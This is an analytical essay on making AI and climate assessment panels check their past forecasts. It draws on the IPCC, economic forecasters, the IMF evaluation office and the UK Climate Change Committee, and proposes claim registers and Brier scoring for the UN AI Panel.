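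The workshops could recommend changes to how the IPCC works but could not make them. According to the IPCC's *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and Workshop on Methods of Assessment*, both were to produce recommendations for authors, the Bureau, the Panel, researchers and funders to consider. In its report on the knowledge workshop, the IPCC (2026) stresses that the recommendations are not decisions, and that following them depends on groups that include the member governments. However, governments have agreed to some coverage of the subject in the seventh assessment. Skea and colleagues note that the agreed outline for Working Group III refers to the "assessment of policy instruments", and the one for Working Group II refers to monitoring and evaluation.

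Researchers made the most detailed proposal a few weeks before the workshop. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) argue that the IPCC's confidence ratings often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could reproduce. They want IPCC authors to base ratings of quantitative policy evaluations on systematic reviews and to show how they reached each rating. Where no review exists, they offer intermediate steps. Klaas Miersch also worked on the systematic review of carbon pricing. In an earlier conference abstract, *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, Miersch and Minx criticised assessments of climate solutions for often falling well short of the standards in health research.

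The proposal has support inside the IPCC. Two of its co-authors, Sherilee Harper and Gerrit Hansen, are respectively a vice-chair and a staff member of Working Group I, and both helped to organise the workshops. The proposal would not remove judgement from the ratings, because someone would still have to decide how serious a bias is, but readers could see that decision and dispute it.

This kind of method would be useful for AI policy because agreement between studies can be misleading. Suppose five studies of hiring software all find little bias, but all rely on audits that employers chose to publish. Authors who gave most weight to the agreement might express high confidence. If they had to rate the studies' risk of bias separately from their agreement, they would see that all five omit employers that kept their results private, whose software is the most likely to be biased.

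## How could a panel be bound to check its earlier statements?

Neither the UN AI Panel nor the International AI Safety Report has a duty to check its earlier statements. The recent record of AI forecasts suggests that both would find mistakes if they looked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that almost everyone had expected less AI progress than occurred.

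| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
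| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026 |

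Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Several of the misses in the table came from a single wrong guess about the speed of progress. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one, but the faster trend continued.

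A different choice of forecasts gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the loudest public predictions about AI. Five had been resolved by August 2026, and the only correct one was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four, including a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, were all overestimates. A review of bold predictions will find overconfidence, while a review of survey medians may well find excessive caution. An assessment body should therefore list its statements for later checking when it publishes them, before anyone knows which will turn out to be right.

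Most of Todd's forecasters expected too little, and an AI panel that did the same would make a different mistake from the one Tol sees at the IPCC. A scenario with perfectly run policies makes climate action look cheaper than it is, whereas a forecast that is too slow leaves a government with less time to prepare than it thinks. The closer parallel is solar power, where climate modellers underestimated the fall in costs for years. Todd scored individuals and survey groups, so it is only an inference that a panel would also expect too little. But Maria Ressa described the UN report as the floor of its members' concern, which suggests that a text 40 people must accept may understate what some of them expect.

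### Was the UN Panel's doubling time wrong?

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over a year, task length would grow 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months, 8-fold if it doubled every four months and 10-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months.

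Both figures are for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The Panel's range matches METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which gave a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. The range therefore combines a long-run average with a more recent one, but it is easy to misread as a margin of error.

The rate also depends on the tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend.

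| Trend since | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the test shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although it was measuring largely the same AI systems. Its confidence interval for that trend was 107 to 161 days. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is just inside that interval. By then METR had changed the test again. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and others that are more open-ended.

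The two figures therefore don't show that AI progress sped up between July and November. A better criticism of the Panel is that METR had published the 89-day figure (2.9 months) five months before the Panel's report came out. By then, the Panel's range was out of date as a guide to recent progress, though it fairly described the period since 2019. The Panel's sentence gives no starting date, so a later panel checking it would first have to guess whether it referred to recent progress or to the whole period since 2019.

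### How economic forecasters check themselves

Official economic forecasters have more experience of this problem. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires it to assess the accuracy of its earlier forecasts at least once every financial year. In its Forecast Evaluation Reports, the OBR breaks errors down by cause, separating the effect of policies that ministers announced after the forecast from its own mistakes about the economy.

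These reviews have changed the forecasts, though slowly. After the financial crisis, the OBR kept expecting productivity growth to return to near its earlier rate, and growth kept falling short. The error had been visible for several years when the OBR announced, in its October 2017 evaluation, that it would lower this assumption significantly. The next month it cut expected productivity growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year. The Act requires the OBR to examine its errors every year but lets it decide what to do about them.

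The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) regularly reviews its forecasts, though it has no annual statutory duty like the OBR's. It compares its economic forecasts with those of the White House and with an average of private forecasts, which helps to show whether an error was avoidable. Its budget projections assume that current law will not change, so when it checks them, it removes the estimated effects of laws passed later. The CBO also uses the size of its past errors to set the range of uncertainty around new projections.

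The Bank of England commissioned a one-off review after a conspicuous forecasting failure. In November 2021 it expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring, but inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. The reviewer, former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, reported in 2024 that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks had done about as badly. One of his 12 recommendations was that staff should routinely highlight large errors and their sources, especially errors that unexpected changes in the forecast's assumptions, such as energy prices, could not explain. The Bank promised to act on all 12, and has since published alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast.

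The UN AI Panel could be given a duty to check its earlier statements in similar ways. The General Assembly could add one to the Panel's terms of reference when it considers their future in the session that opens in September 2027. The Panel could start sooner, since its co-chairs and vice-chairs write its procedures and could add the rule themselves, but their successors could drop it just as easily. For the International AI Safety Report, the UK government could add the duty to its published principles and procedures. Waiting for an outside review after a failure would be the weakest choice, because earlier reports might be too vague for a reviewer to tell what had failed.

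### From a sentence to a test

A panel could satisfy a loosely written duty with a few paragraphs of general reflection, so the rule needs to specify the steps:

1. With each report, the panel publishes a claim register, a public list of the report's checkable statements, each with a date and a test for deciding whether it came true. Each uncertain claim also has a probability.
2. The panel fixes every test in advance. It names the source of the data and a rule to follow if that source changes.
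3. When a claim falls due, two outside scorers who had no part in the report judge it separately and publish their reasons. A third scorer settles any disagreement.
4. The panel publishes the scores at least two months before its next report, while its authors can still use them.
5. In the next report, the authors explain each large error. They state whether the cause was a wrong assumption, bad data, a faulty method or bad luck, and what they have changed.

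The UN Panel's July report offers a sentence to try this on. If the present rate of improvement continues, the Panel writes, AI agents will "soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks". By November public models could complete METR's new tasks up to a length of 27 hours, as Kinniment and colleagues found. That is more than three eight-hour working days but less than one working week, so the prediction had come true for "days" and not for "weeks". "Soon" could mean almost any date. In a register, the claim might look like this, with an invented probability:

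| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least one public AI system completes software tasks of 80 hours, or two working weeks, half the time |
| Date | 30 June 2027 |
| Probability | 60% |
| Test | METR's central estimate for the best public system |
| If METR changes its tasks | The scorers use the new tasks, and also report the result on the old ones if METR still publishes it |
| If METR publishes nothing | The scorers mark the claim "unresolved" and leave it out of the average |

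The fallback rules matter because existing tests may not be able to settle a claim. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks METR was using in the summer of 2026. A panel that registered the claim in July could have settled it only with a test that METR had not yet released. Economic forecasters seldom face this problem, because statistics offices measure inflation in much the same way from year to year.

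A test can also be too imprecise to check a claim. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest such task at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that the true figure would be between about 15 and 40 hours. Only seven weeks later, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, she judged the forecast much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). But the 95% confidence interval for the new measurement was 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains the forecast's entire range. If the December measurement were that imprecise, a scorer could not say with any confidence whether the true figure was inside the forecast's range.

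The rate of growth is easier to estimate than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data with more uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) acknowledged that recent models' results fell by up to 20% when it corrected a modelling mistake in March. A change of that size could turn a claim from true to false if the result was close to the threshold.

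Equal growth in task length may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A panel that projects a past doubling time into the future should therefore state the range of task lengths used to estimate it.

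The register must also name the kind of work each statement covers. METR (2026) reports that the tasks AI can manage are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Work inside companies may differ even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that the benchmark trend implied tasks of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability by September 2026, 133 times the figure derived from OpenAI's internal data. The internal figure would be about 12 minutes. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. But the charts may be accurate for a narrower kind of work, since METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while much of a company's work has neither. In either case, an assessment would be wrong to present the 26.7 hours as a measure of ordinary work.

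The register should also include claims about policy, which will often be the hardest to settle. For example, a panel might write that mandatory audits will reduce bias in hiring software within two years. If nobody has evaluated the audits by then, the scorers can only mark the claim "unresolved" and describe the missing data. The register would still show publicly which policy claims were untested, so the panel could not keep presenting them as tested.

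### How to score probabilities

The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *N* is the number of claims, *p*ᵢ is the probability the panel gave to claim *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Suppose three claims have fallen due:

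| Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 30% | Yes | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Average | | 0.89 / 3 = 0.297 |

The panel scored worse on these three claims than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing about AI would get by giving each claim a 50% chance.

With this score, a panel does best on average by stating what it believes. If it believes that a claim has probability *q* but states *p*, it should expect a score of

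*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term on the right does not depend on what the panel states, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A panel that believes the probability is 80% but cautiously states 60% adds 0.04 to its expected score.

The formula does not stop a panel from choosing easy claims. Ten statements at 99% that all come true would score 0.0001 but give governments no useful information. The remedy is to compare the panel's forecasts with a simple benchmark on the same claims, as the CBO compares its own forecasts with private ones. For AI, the benchmark could be a rule that last year's trend will continue. A panel that can't beat this rule over several years has added little to the published figures, at least on those claims.

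### What could go wrong?

Authors who expect to be scored may write more vaguely. A claim such as "AI could affect many jobs" cannot be scored. Outside scorers should therefore help to choose the claims, and should publish how many of the report's statements about the future were too vague to register for scoring. The IPCC partly solves this problem with a fixed vocabulary for probability, in which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. An AI panel could adopt the same scale, so that readers would see ordinary words and scorers could use the corresponding numbers.

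The register can include conditional claims, even though scorers cannot simply mark a conditional scenario wrong. Suppose a panel writes that AI will pass some test by 2028 if computing power keeps growing fivefold a year. If growth is only threefold, the scorers set the claim aside. The panel should also give a probability for the condition, since otherwise it could be wrong about every condition without losing any points. If the condition fails only partly, the scorers could adjust for the difference, as the CBO does, provided they can estimate its effect.

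Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own AI 2027 scenario in another way. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* compares the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario. By early 2026 the quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, a development that the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18 months. The 65% figure gave each category equal weight. Giving each prediction equal weight instead raised the average to 75% and the median to 84%. They used the lower, less flattering figure as their headline, but another team might not have, so a panel should fix the method in advance and let outsiders apply it. Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period, despite its error.

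Warnings are harder to score, because people may act on them. Suppose a panel gives a 30% chance of a major AI-assisted attack on a power grid within two years, governments strengthen their defences, and no attack happens. The warning may have been right and useful, or there may never have been much danger. To tell which, someone has to estimate what would have happened without the new defences. The panel can at least register the warning as conditional on present safeguards and list in advance the measures that would void it. If it decides afterwards which measures count, it can excuse any false alarm. Many other claims don't have this problem, because nobody is likely to slow the growth of a test score just because a panel forecast it.

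A score based on a few claims is less reliable than it may seem. Suppose the probabilities in the Brier example, 80%, 60% and 30%, were exactly right and the three events were independent. The panel would still have about a 30% chance of scoring worse than 0.25. With ten claims at each probability, the chance would fall below 10%. But claims about AI are often not independent, as the misses in Todd's table show, and 30 claims that all depend on the speed of progress may provide only as much information as a few independent ones. Whether a panel keeps its mandate or funding should therefore never depend on one year's score. Errors in the same direction over several reports would be more informative.

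Todd's experience gives some reason to think feedback helps. By the end of 2025 Todd had stopped assuming that the faster trend would fade, and reports that later forecasts were more accurate. But this is one person's account, and changing a personal forecast is easier than changing the view of 40 people.

The work would be manageable for an annual report if the panel registered only its most important claims. If it registered 30 and each took two scorers half a day, scoring would take 30 person-days a year, none of them from panel members. The members would still have to draft the claims and explain the errors, which is a real burden for a panel that had about three months to write its first report.

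At least half the claims should be checkable within a year, or the scorers would have little to publish. In the AI Forecast Ledger, for example, seven of the 12 predictions are still open. The current members' terms end in February 2029, so for claims that come due after that, the secretariat would have to keep the register and the next members would have to explain any errors. The next members might find it easier to be frank about mistakes they didn't make.

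## Would different control or an outside evaluator make a panel more candid?

A duty to check old claims is useful only if the checkers are free to report what they find. In *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, Tol proposes to secure that freedom by changing who controls the IPCC. He rules out abolishing it, because negotiators without a common knowledge base would soon be arguing about facts again. He also thinks it is too well established to replace, and that a purely academic IPCC would lose the political support it depends on. He would therefore leave it with governments but move it from foreign ministries and environment agencies to departments of higher education, research funding agencies or national academies of science.

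### Would research ministries be freer of politics?

Tol points out that governments already keep some institutions, such as central banks and budget watchdogs, at a distance from politicians. He argues that political support was crucial in the IPCC's early years, but that the IPCC has now won it and can be more independent. He expects research bodies to nominate authors for their academic record, which would attract better scholars and produce a Bureau less dominated by "apparatchiks".

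Putting research ministries in control would have helped most in Berlin in 2014, where climate negotiators cut the section on their own negotiations. Research ministry officials would have had no negotiating position to protect. The change would have made less difference to the cost studies missing from the sixth assessment, since governments did not edit the relevant chapter line by line, though better-qualified authors might have included those studies.

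The IPCC would struggle to impose the change, however, because each government chooses its own delegation and contact point. A government that wanted to protect its record could keep sending diplomats, or tell its research officials what to say. Research ministers sit in the same cabinets as environment ministers, and some national academies are state bodies.

Under a unanimity rule, a few such governments are enough. Suppose 100 delegations attend, and each has an independent 5% chance of objecting to a sentence that criticises past policy. The sentence survives only if nobody objects, and the chance of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Now suppose research officials would object only 1% of the time:

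| Who attends | Objections needed to remove the sentence | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 delegations from the present ministries | 1 | 0.6% |
| 50 from the present ministries, 50 from research ministries | 1 | 5% |
| 100 from research ministries | 1 | 37% |
| 100 from the present ministries | 10 | 97% |

In this example, changing the voting rule helps far more than changing the ministries. Real delegations coordinate, so a determined group could still collect ten objections, and a government that lost the vote could disown the sentence. But Tol's remedy keeps the unanimity rule, which gives the most reluctant government its power to block a sentence.

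Research funders also have interests, because many pay for the models whose forecasts an ex post review would test. Part of Tol's complaint is that the IPCC protects its past work, and a panel run by the modellers' funders might protect that work more.

Governments might also pay less attention to the findings. In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) drew on interviews and round tables with IPCC participants and researchers to advise on a new panel on antimicrobial resistance. They conclude that those who must act on an assessment need to help produce it. They accept that this brings politics into the process, and list ways of managing it, such as a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. They also note that the choice of a panel's parent body affects which government departments deal with it. For example,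 a science ministry might accept a finding about carbon taxes that the finance ministry then ignores. Their conclusion about participation is a judgement from experience, and no panel has tried both arrangements, but it casts doubt on Tol's assumption that political support, once won, will last.

Tol also proposes widening the Synthesis Report, which currently adds nothing to the three working group reports. New chapters would cover research that fits none of the working groups, especially comparisons of the cost of cutting emissions with the damage avoided. They would fill a gap that dates from the reorganisation after the second assessment, but would do little for ex post evaluation, which already has a place in Working Group III.

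A smaller suggestion in the same paper addresses the problem more directly. Researchers routinely update emissions data and projections, and Tol thinks the IPCC could use these updates to assess how well past policies have worked, starting with the first global stocktake. That stocktake ended in 2023 without any such change. The IPCC has struggled even to align its schedule with the stocktakes. According to Bomzan, it began considering this in 2017, with three options: a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update halfway, or the usual seven-year cycle with special reports. The group that studied them deadlocked.

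### What happened when outsiders reviewed the IPCC?

National academies do not control the IPCC, but they have reviewed it. In early 2010, shortly after someone released climate scientists' private emails, it emerged that the IPCC's fourth assessment had wrongly suggested that Himalayan glaciers might disappear by 2035. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an alliance of science academies, to review the IPCC, and the Council reported that August.

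Beck and Siebenhüner summarise the Council's findings in *Learning*, a chapter on how the IPCC responds to criticism. The Council rejected the charge that authors had deliberately manipulated the reports, and found that the most prominent statements were correct. But it criticised the IPCC's lack of openness about how it chose authors, reviewers and sources, and concluded that the IPCC could no longer do its job without fundamental changes to its management. The Council also found that some authors had attached "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute.

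The academies could identify problems with the IPCC, but its member governments decided how to respond. In 2011 the IPCC revised its rules on selecting authors, reviewing drafts and correcting errors, while keeping government approval and decisions by consensus. Beck and Siebenhüner argue that these two arrangements narrowed the reform to a "lowest common denominator" that every government could accept.

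Beck and Siebenhüner distinguish between adaptive learning, in which an organisation adjusts its procedures, and reflexive learning, in which it reconsiders its aims and basic assumptions. The IPCC has substantially revised its procedures at least three times, in 1993, 1999 and 2010, and Beck and Siebenhüner count nearly all the changes as adaptive. The exception followed a dispute in 1995, when critics accused authors of evading the review rules and falsifying results for political reasons. The IPCC responded by making its quality control much more formal, which protected it better from attack but made the scientific work less flexible.

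This classification is demanding, since an organisation that promptly corrected every error but never questioned its purpose would count as merely adaptive. Good adaptive learning might be enough for checking past claims. The more serious finding is that an outside review can be thorough and public and still leave reform to the people it criticised.

The biodiversity panel, IPBES, has gone further than the IPCC by making independent review part of its founding arrangements. As at the IPCC, governments approve its summaries line by line. An external panel reviewed its first work programme and, in 2019, judged the assessments credible but wanted IPBES to do more to help governments use them. Governments received the review at the session that adopted the next work programme, and asked IPBES's officers to take the recommendations into account. The review was well timed, but it examined how well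 IPBES worked as an organisation and did not systematically compare earlier findings with events. Reviewers will seldom make that comparison unless the terms of the review require it.

### The IPCC's unfinished review of itself

The IPCC has come close to adopting such a requirement. Its *Ad Hoc Group on Lessons Learned from the Sixth Assessment Cycle* (2024) lists about 100 suggestions, including one to continue to "review and verify IPCC report findings against actual outcomes". The list assigns this job to the Bureau and says it needs no extra resources or rule changes. But the suggestion has no date, method or named reviewer, and the group did not endorse the list as a consensus.

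During the group's discussions, Iran asked for a comparison between scenarios and reality. A co-chair noted the point but replied that the group had no mandate for scientific assessment. The request was fairly safe for a government to make, because the comparison would embarrass governments less than the people who built the models.

The overdue review of the IPCC's principles and procedures could turn the suggestion into a rule. The Bureau prepared proposals in 2020, but the Panel put them off because it was meeting online, according to a committee record (IPCC, 2026). In Bangkok in March 2026, the Bureau offered 12 priorities, including author selection, conflicts of interest and the use of AI. Templeton and Wilkins list all 12, and none concerns checking earlier findings. The IPCC's legal officer advised that changes in practice or guidance could deal with each of them, although amending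 the rules would be a better way to handle conflicts of interest. The Bureau could probably start checking old findings through a similar change, without waiting for the review.

Waiting might be risky, because a review can also strengthen governments' control. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia wanted every decision, including procedural ones, to require consensus, and India also wanted no decisions without it. The Netherlands opposed extending the requirement. Colombia suggested declaring the review finished until 2031, but Saudi Arabia replied that it had only just begun. Governments next meet in person in Singapore in March 2027, as Carbon Brief reports.

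### An evaluator inside the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors economies and lends to governments in difficulty, has had an Independent Evaluation Office since 2001. The office is independent of the fund's managers and reports to the IMF's executive board, which represents member governments. The board appoints the director, who cannot take a staff job at the IMF afterwards and so has less reason to please its managers.

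In 2011 the office severely criticised the IMF for giving few clear warnings before the financial crisis. It blamed groupthink, an internal culture that discouraged dissent, and a belief that a major crisis in a large rich economy was unlikely. It also found that political pressure had contributed, and that some staff thought expressing strong contrary views could damage their careers. Tol sees the same two faults, political pressure and self-protection, at the IPCC.

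Its 2014 evaluation of forecasts is an even closer model for an assessment body. The office found that short-term growth forecasts for countries borrowing from the IMF were mostly unbiased, but tended to be too optimistic in high-profile cases with exceptionally large loans. Averaging all the forecasts would have hidden this optimism. An evaluator of an AI panel could likewise compare the panel's claims about policies sponsored by its donors or its members' employers with its other claims.

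The IMF has made changes since these evaluations, including a new framework in 2012 that linked its monitoring of individual countries more closely to its monitoring of the world economy. The crisis had already created pressure for reform, so it is hard to say how much the office contributed. The IMF's managers must draw up a plan to carry out any recommendation the board endorses, but an outside review of the office in 2018 called for stronger follow-up.

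Even an evaluator with formal access to records may find some missing. When the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined the fund's loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal, it could not find some documents on sensitive matters, and in some cases could not establish who had made a decision. The UN AI Panel does not publish its drafts or comments, so an evaluator there would lack them unless the Panel agreed to keep them and hand them over.

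### A critic that ministers must answer

Britain's Climate Change Committee examines the government's record rather than its own. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, it must report to Parliament each year on progress in cutting emissions, normally by the end of June, and ministers must publish a reply by mid-October.

The Committee has been blunt. In June 2023 it said it was markedly less confident than a year earlier that Britain would meet its targets. In July 2024 it found that credible plans covered only a third of the cuts needed for the 2030 target. UK and devolved ministers appoint its members, and public money funds its work, so a body that governments appoint and fund can still criticise their policies. Unlike the IPCC, the Committee does not need ministers' approval for its text, and the date of its report is set by law.

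The duty to reply does not require the government to act. In September 2023, before the reply to that year's report was due, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars by five years, to 2035. The arrangement also depends on political support. In October 2025 the Conservative Party, whose MPs had mostly voted for the Act, promised to repeal it.

The Committee is only a partial model for evaluating policies after the fact. Its judgements about whether plans are credible concern the future, and a fall in emissions does not show which policy caused it. The Act also does not require the Committee to check its own earlier advice. The Committee is therefore good evidence that a public body can criticise its government, but weaker evidence on whether such a body will criticise itself.

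### What could the UN AI Panel adopt?

Governments do not approve the UN AI Panel's text, so Tol's remedy would correct less there than at the IPCC. It could still improve the choice of members. A government could let its national academy choose whom to nominate without a new resolution. The General Assembly, whose delegates are mostly diplomats, would still appoint the members.

The Panel could make several other changes by itself. For example, it is already allowed to publish thematic briefs, and could use one to examine what its July 2026 report got right and wrong. The brief would be quick to produce, and would work best with the outside scorers and claim register described earlier. Without outsiders, the members would be assessing their own work, since all 40 are due to serve until 2029.

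No member recorded a dissent in the first report, and dissenting can be awkward among colleagues who meet every week. The Panel could make disagreement easier to express by publishing how many members support each main finding, without naming them. If 28 of the 40 agree that a policy has failed, readers learn more from that number than from a vaguer sentence that all 40 accept. Dissent would not help with a mistake that every member shares, as the IMF's groupthink shows.

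A separate reviewer is the better protection against shared mistakes and self-protection. A permanent office like the IMF's would probably be too expensive for a panel with four named donors. An outside review once in each three-year term would cost much less, and the Panel could invite a group of academies to carry it out. The terms should cover three things:

1. A sample of past claims, which the reviewers choose, to be compared with events.
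2. Access to drafts, comments and declarations of interest.
3. Publication of the review without the Panel's approval, with the Panel's reply alongside it.

Only the General Assembly could make the review permanent, as with the claim register. A first review would be most useful if published before September 2027, when the Assembly opens the session in which it may decide the Panel's future. By then the reviewers would have little more than a year of outcomes to examine, but they could at least report which claims were too vague to check.

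Requiring governments to reply would be harder. The General Assembly can direct the UN's own staff and budget, but on a matter like this it can only ask governments to respond. It could invite written replies before each Global Dialogue and have the secretariat publish a list of the governments that answered. A binding duty like the British one would require national laws or a treaty. Replies should come after publication, because governments that could comment on criticism beforehand might try to negotiate it away.

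None of these reforms would give the Panel the missing evidence that companies hold. But the Panel could send companies specific requests for data and publish the requests with any refusals. To get the rest of the evidence, regulators would have to require disclosure by law. The Panel could deal with missing methods more easily, by basing its findings on systematic reviews where they exist and publishing how it rated the evidence.

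| Reform | Cause it addresses | Who could adopt it for the UN AI Panel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give research bodies control, or a say in nominations | Political pressure | Each government, for its own nominations | Research bodies may protect work they funded |
| Require several objections to remove a sentence | Political pressure | Not needed, since governments do not approve the text; the IPCC could adopt it by consensus | Governments that lose may disown the finding |
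| Widen the Synthesis Report | None of the four directly; it makes room for neglected research | Not applicable; the IPCC could adopt it | Does little for ex post evaluation |
| Publish dissents or levels of support | Political pressure and self-protection | The Panel | Does not reveal mistakes that all members share |
| Publish a brief on past claims | Self-protection, in part | The Panel | Members judge their own work |
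| Invite an outside review each term | Self-protection | The Panel; the General Assembly could make it permanent | The Panel may ignore the recommendations |
| Create a permanent evaluation office | Self-protection and political pressure | The General Assembly | Cost, and dependence on internal records |
| Ask governments to reply | Political pressure, by making findings harder to ignore | The General Assembly can ask; only national law or a treaty can compel | A reply need not lead to action |
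| Publish data requests and refusals | Missing evidence | The Panel | Companies can still refuse |
| Require companies to disclose data | Missing evidence | National lawmakers and regulators | Companies may exploit narrow definitions, as New York employers could |
| Use systematic reviews and published ratings | Missing method | The Panel | Few evaluations exist to review |
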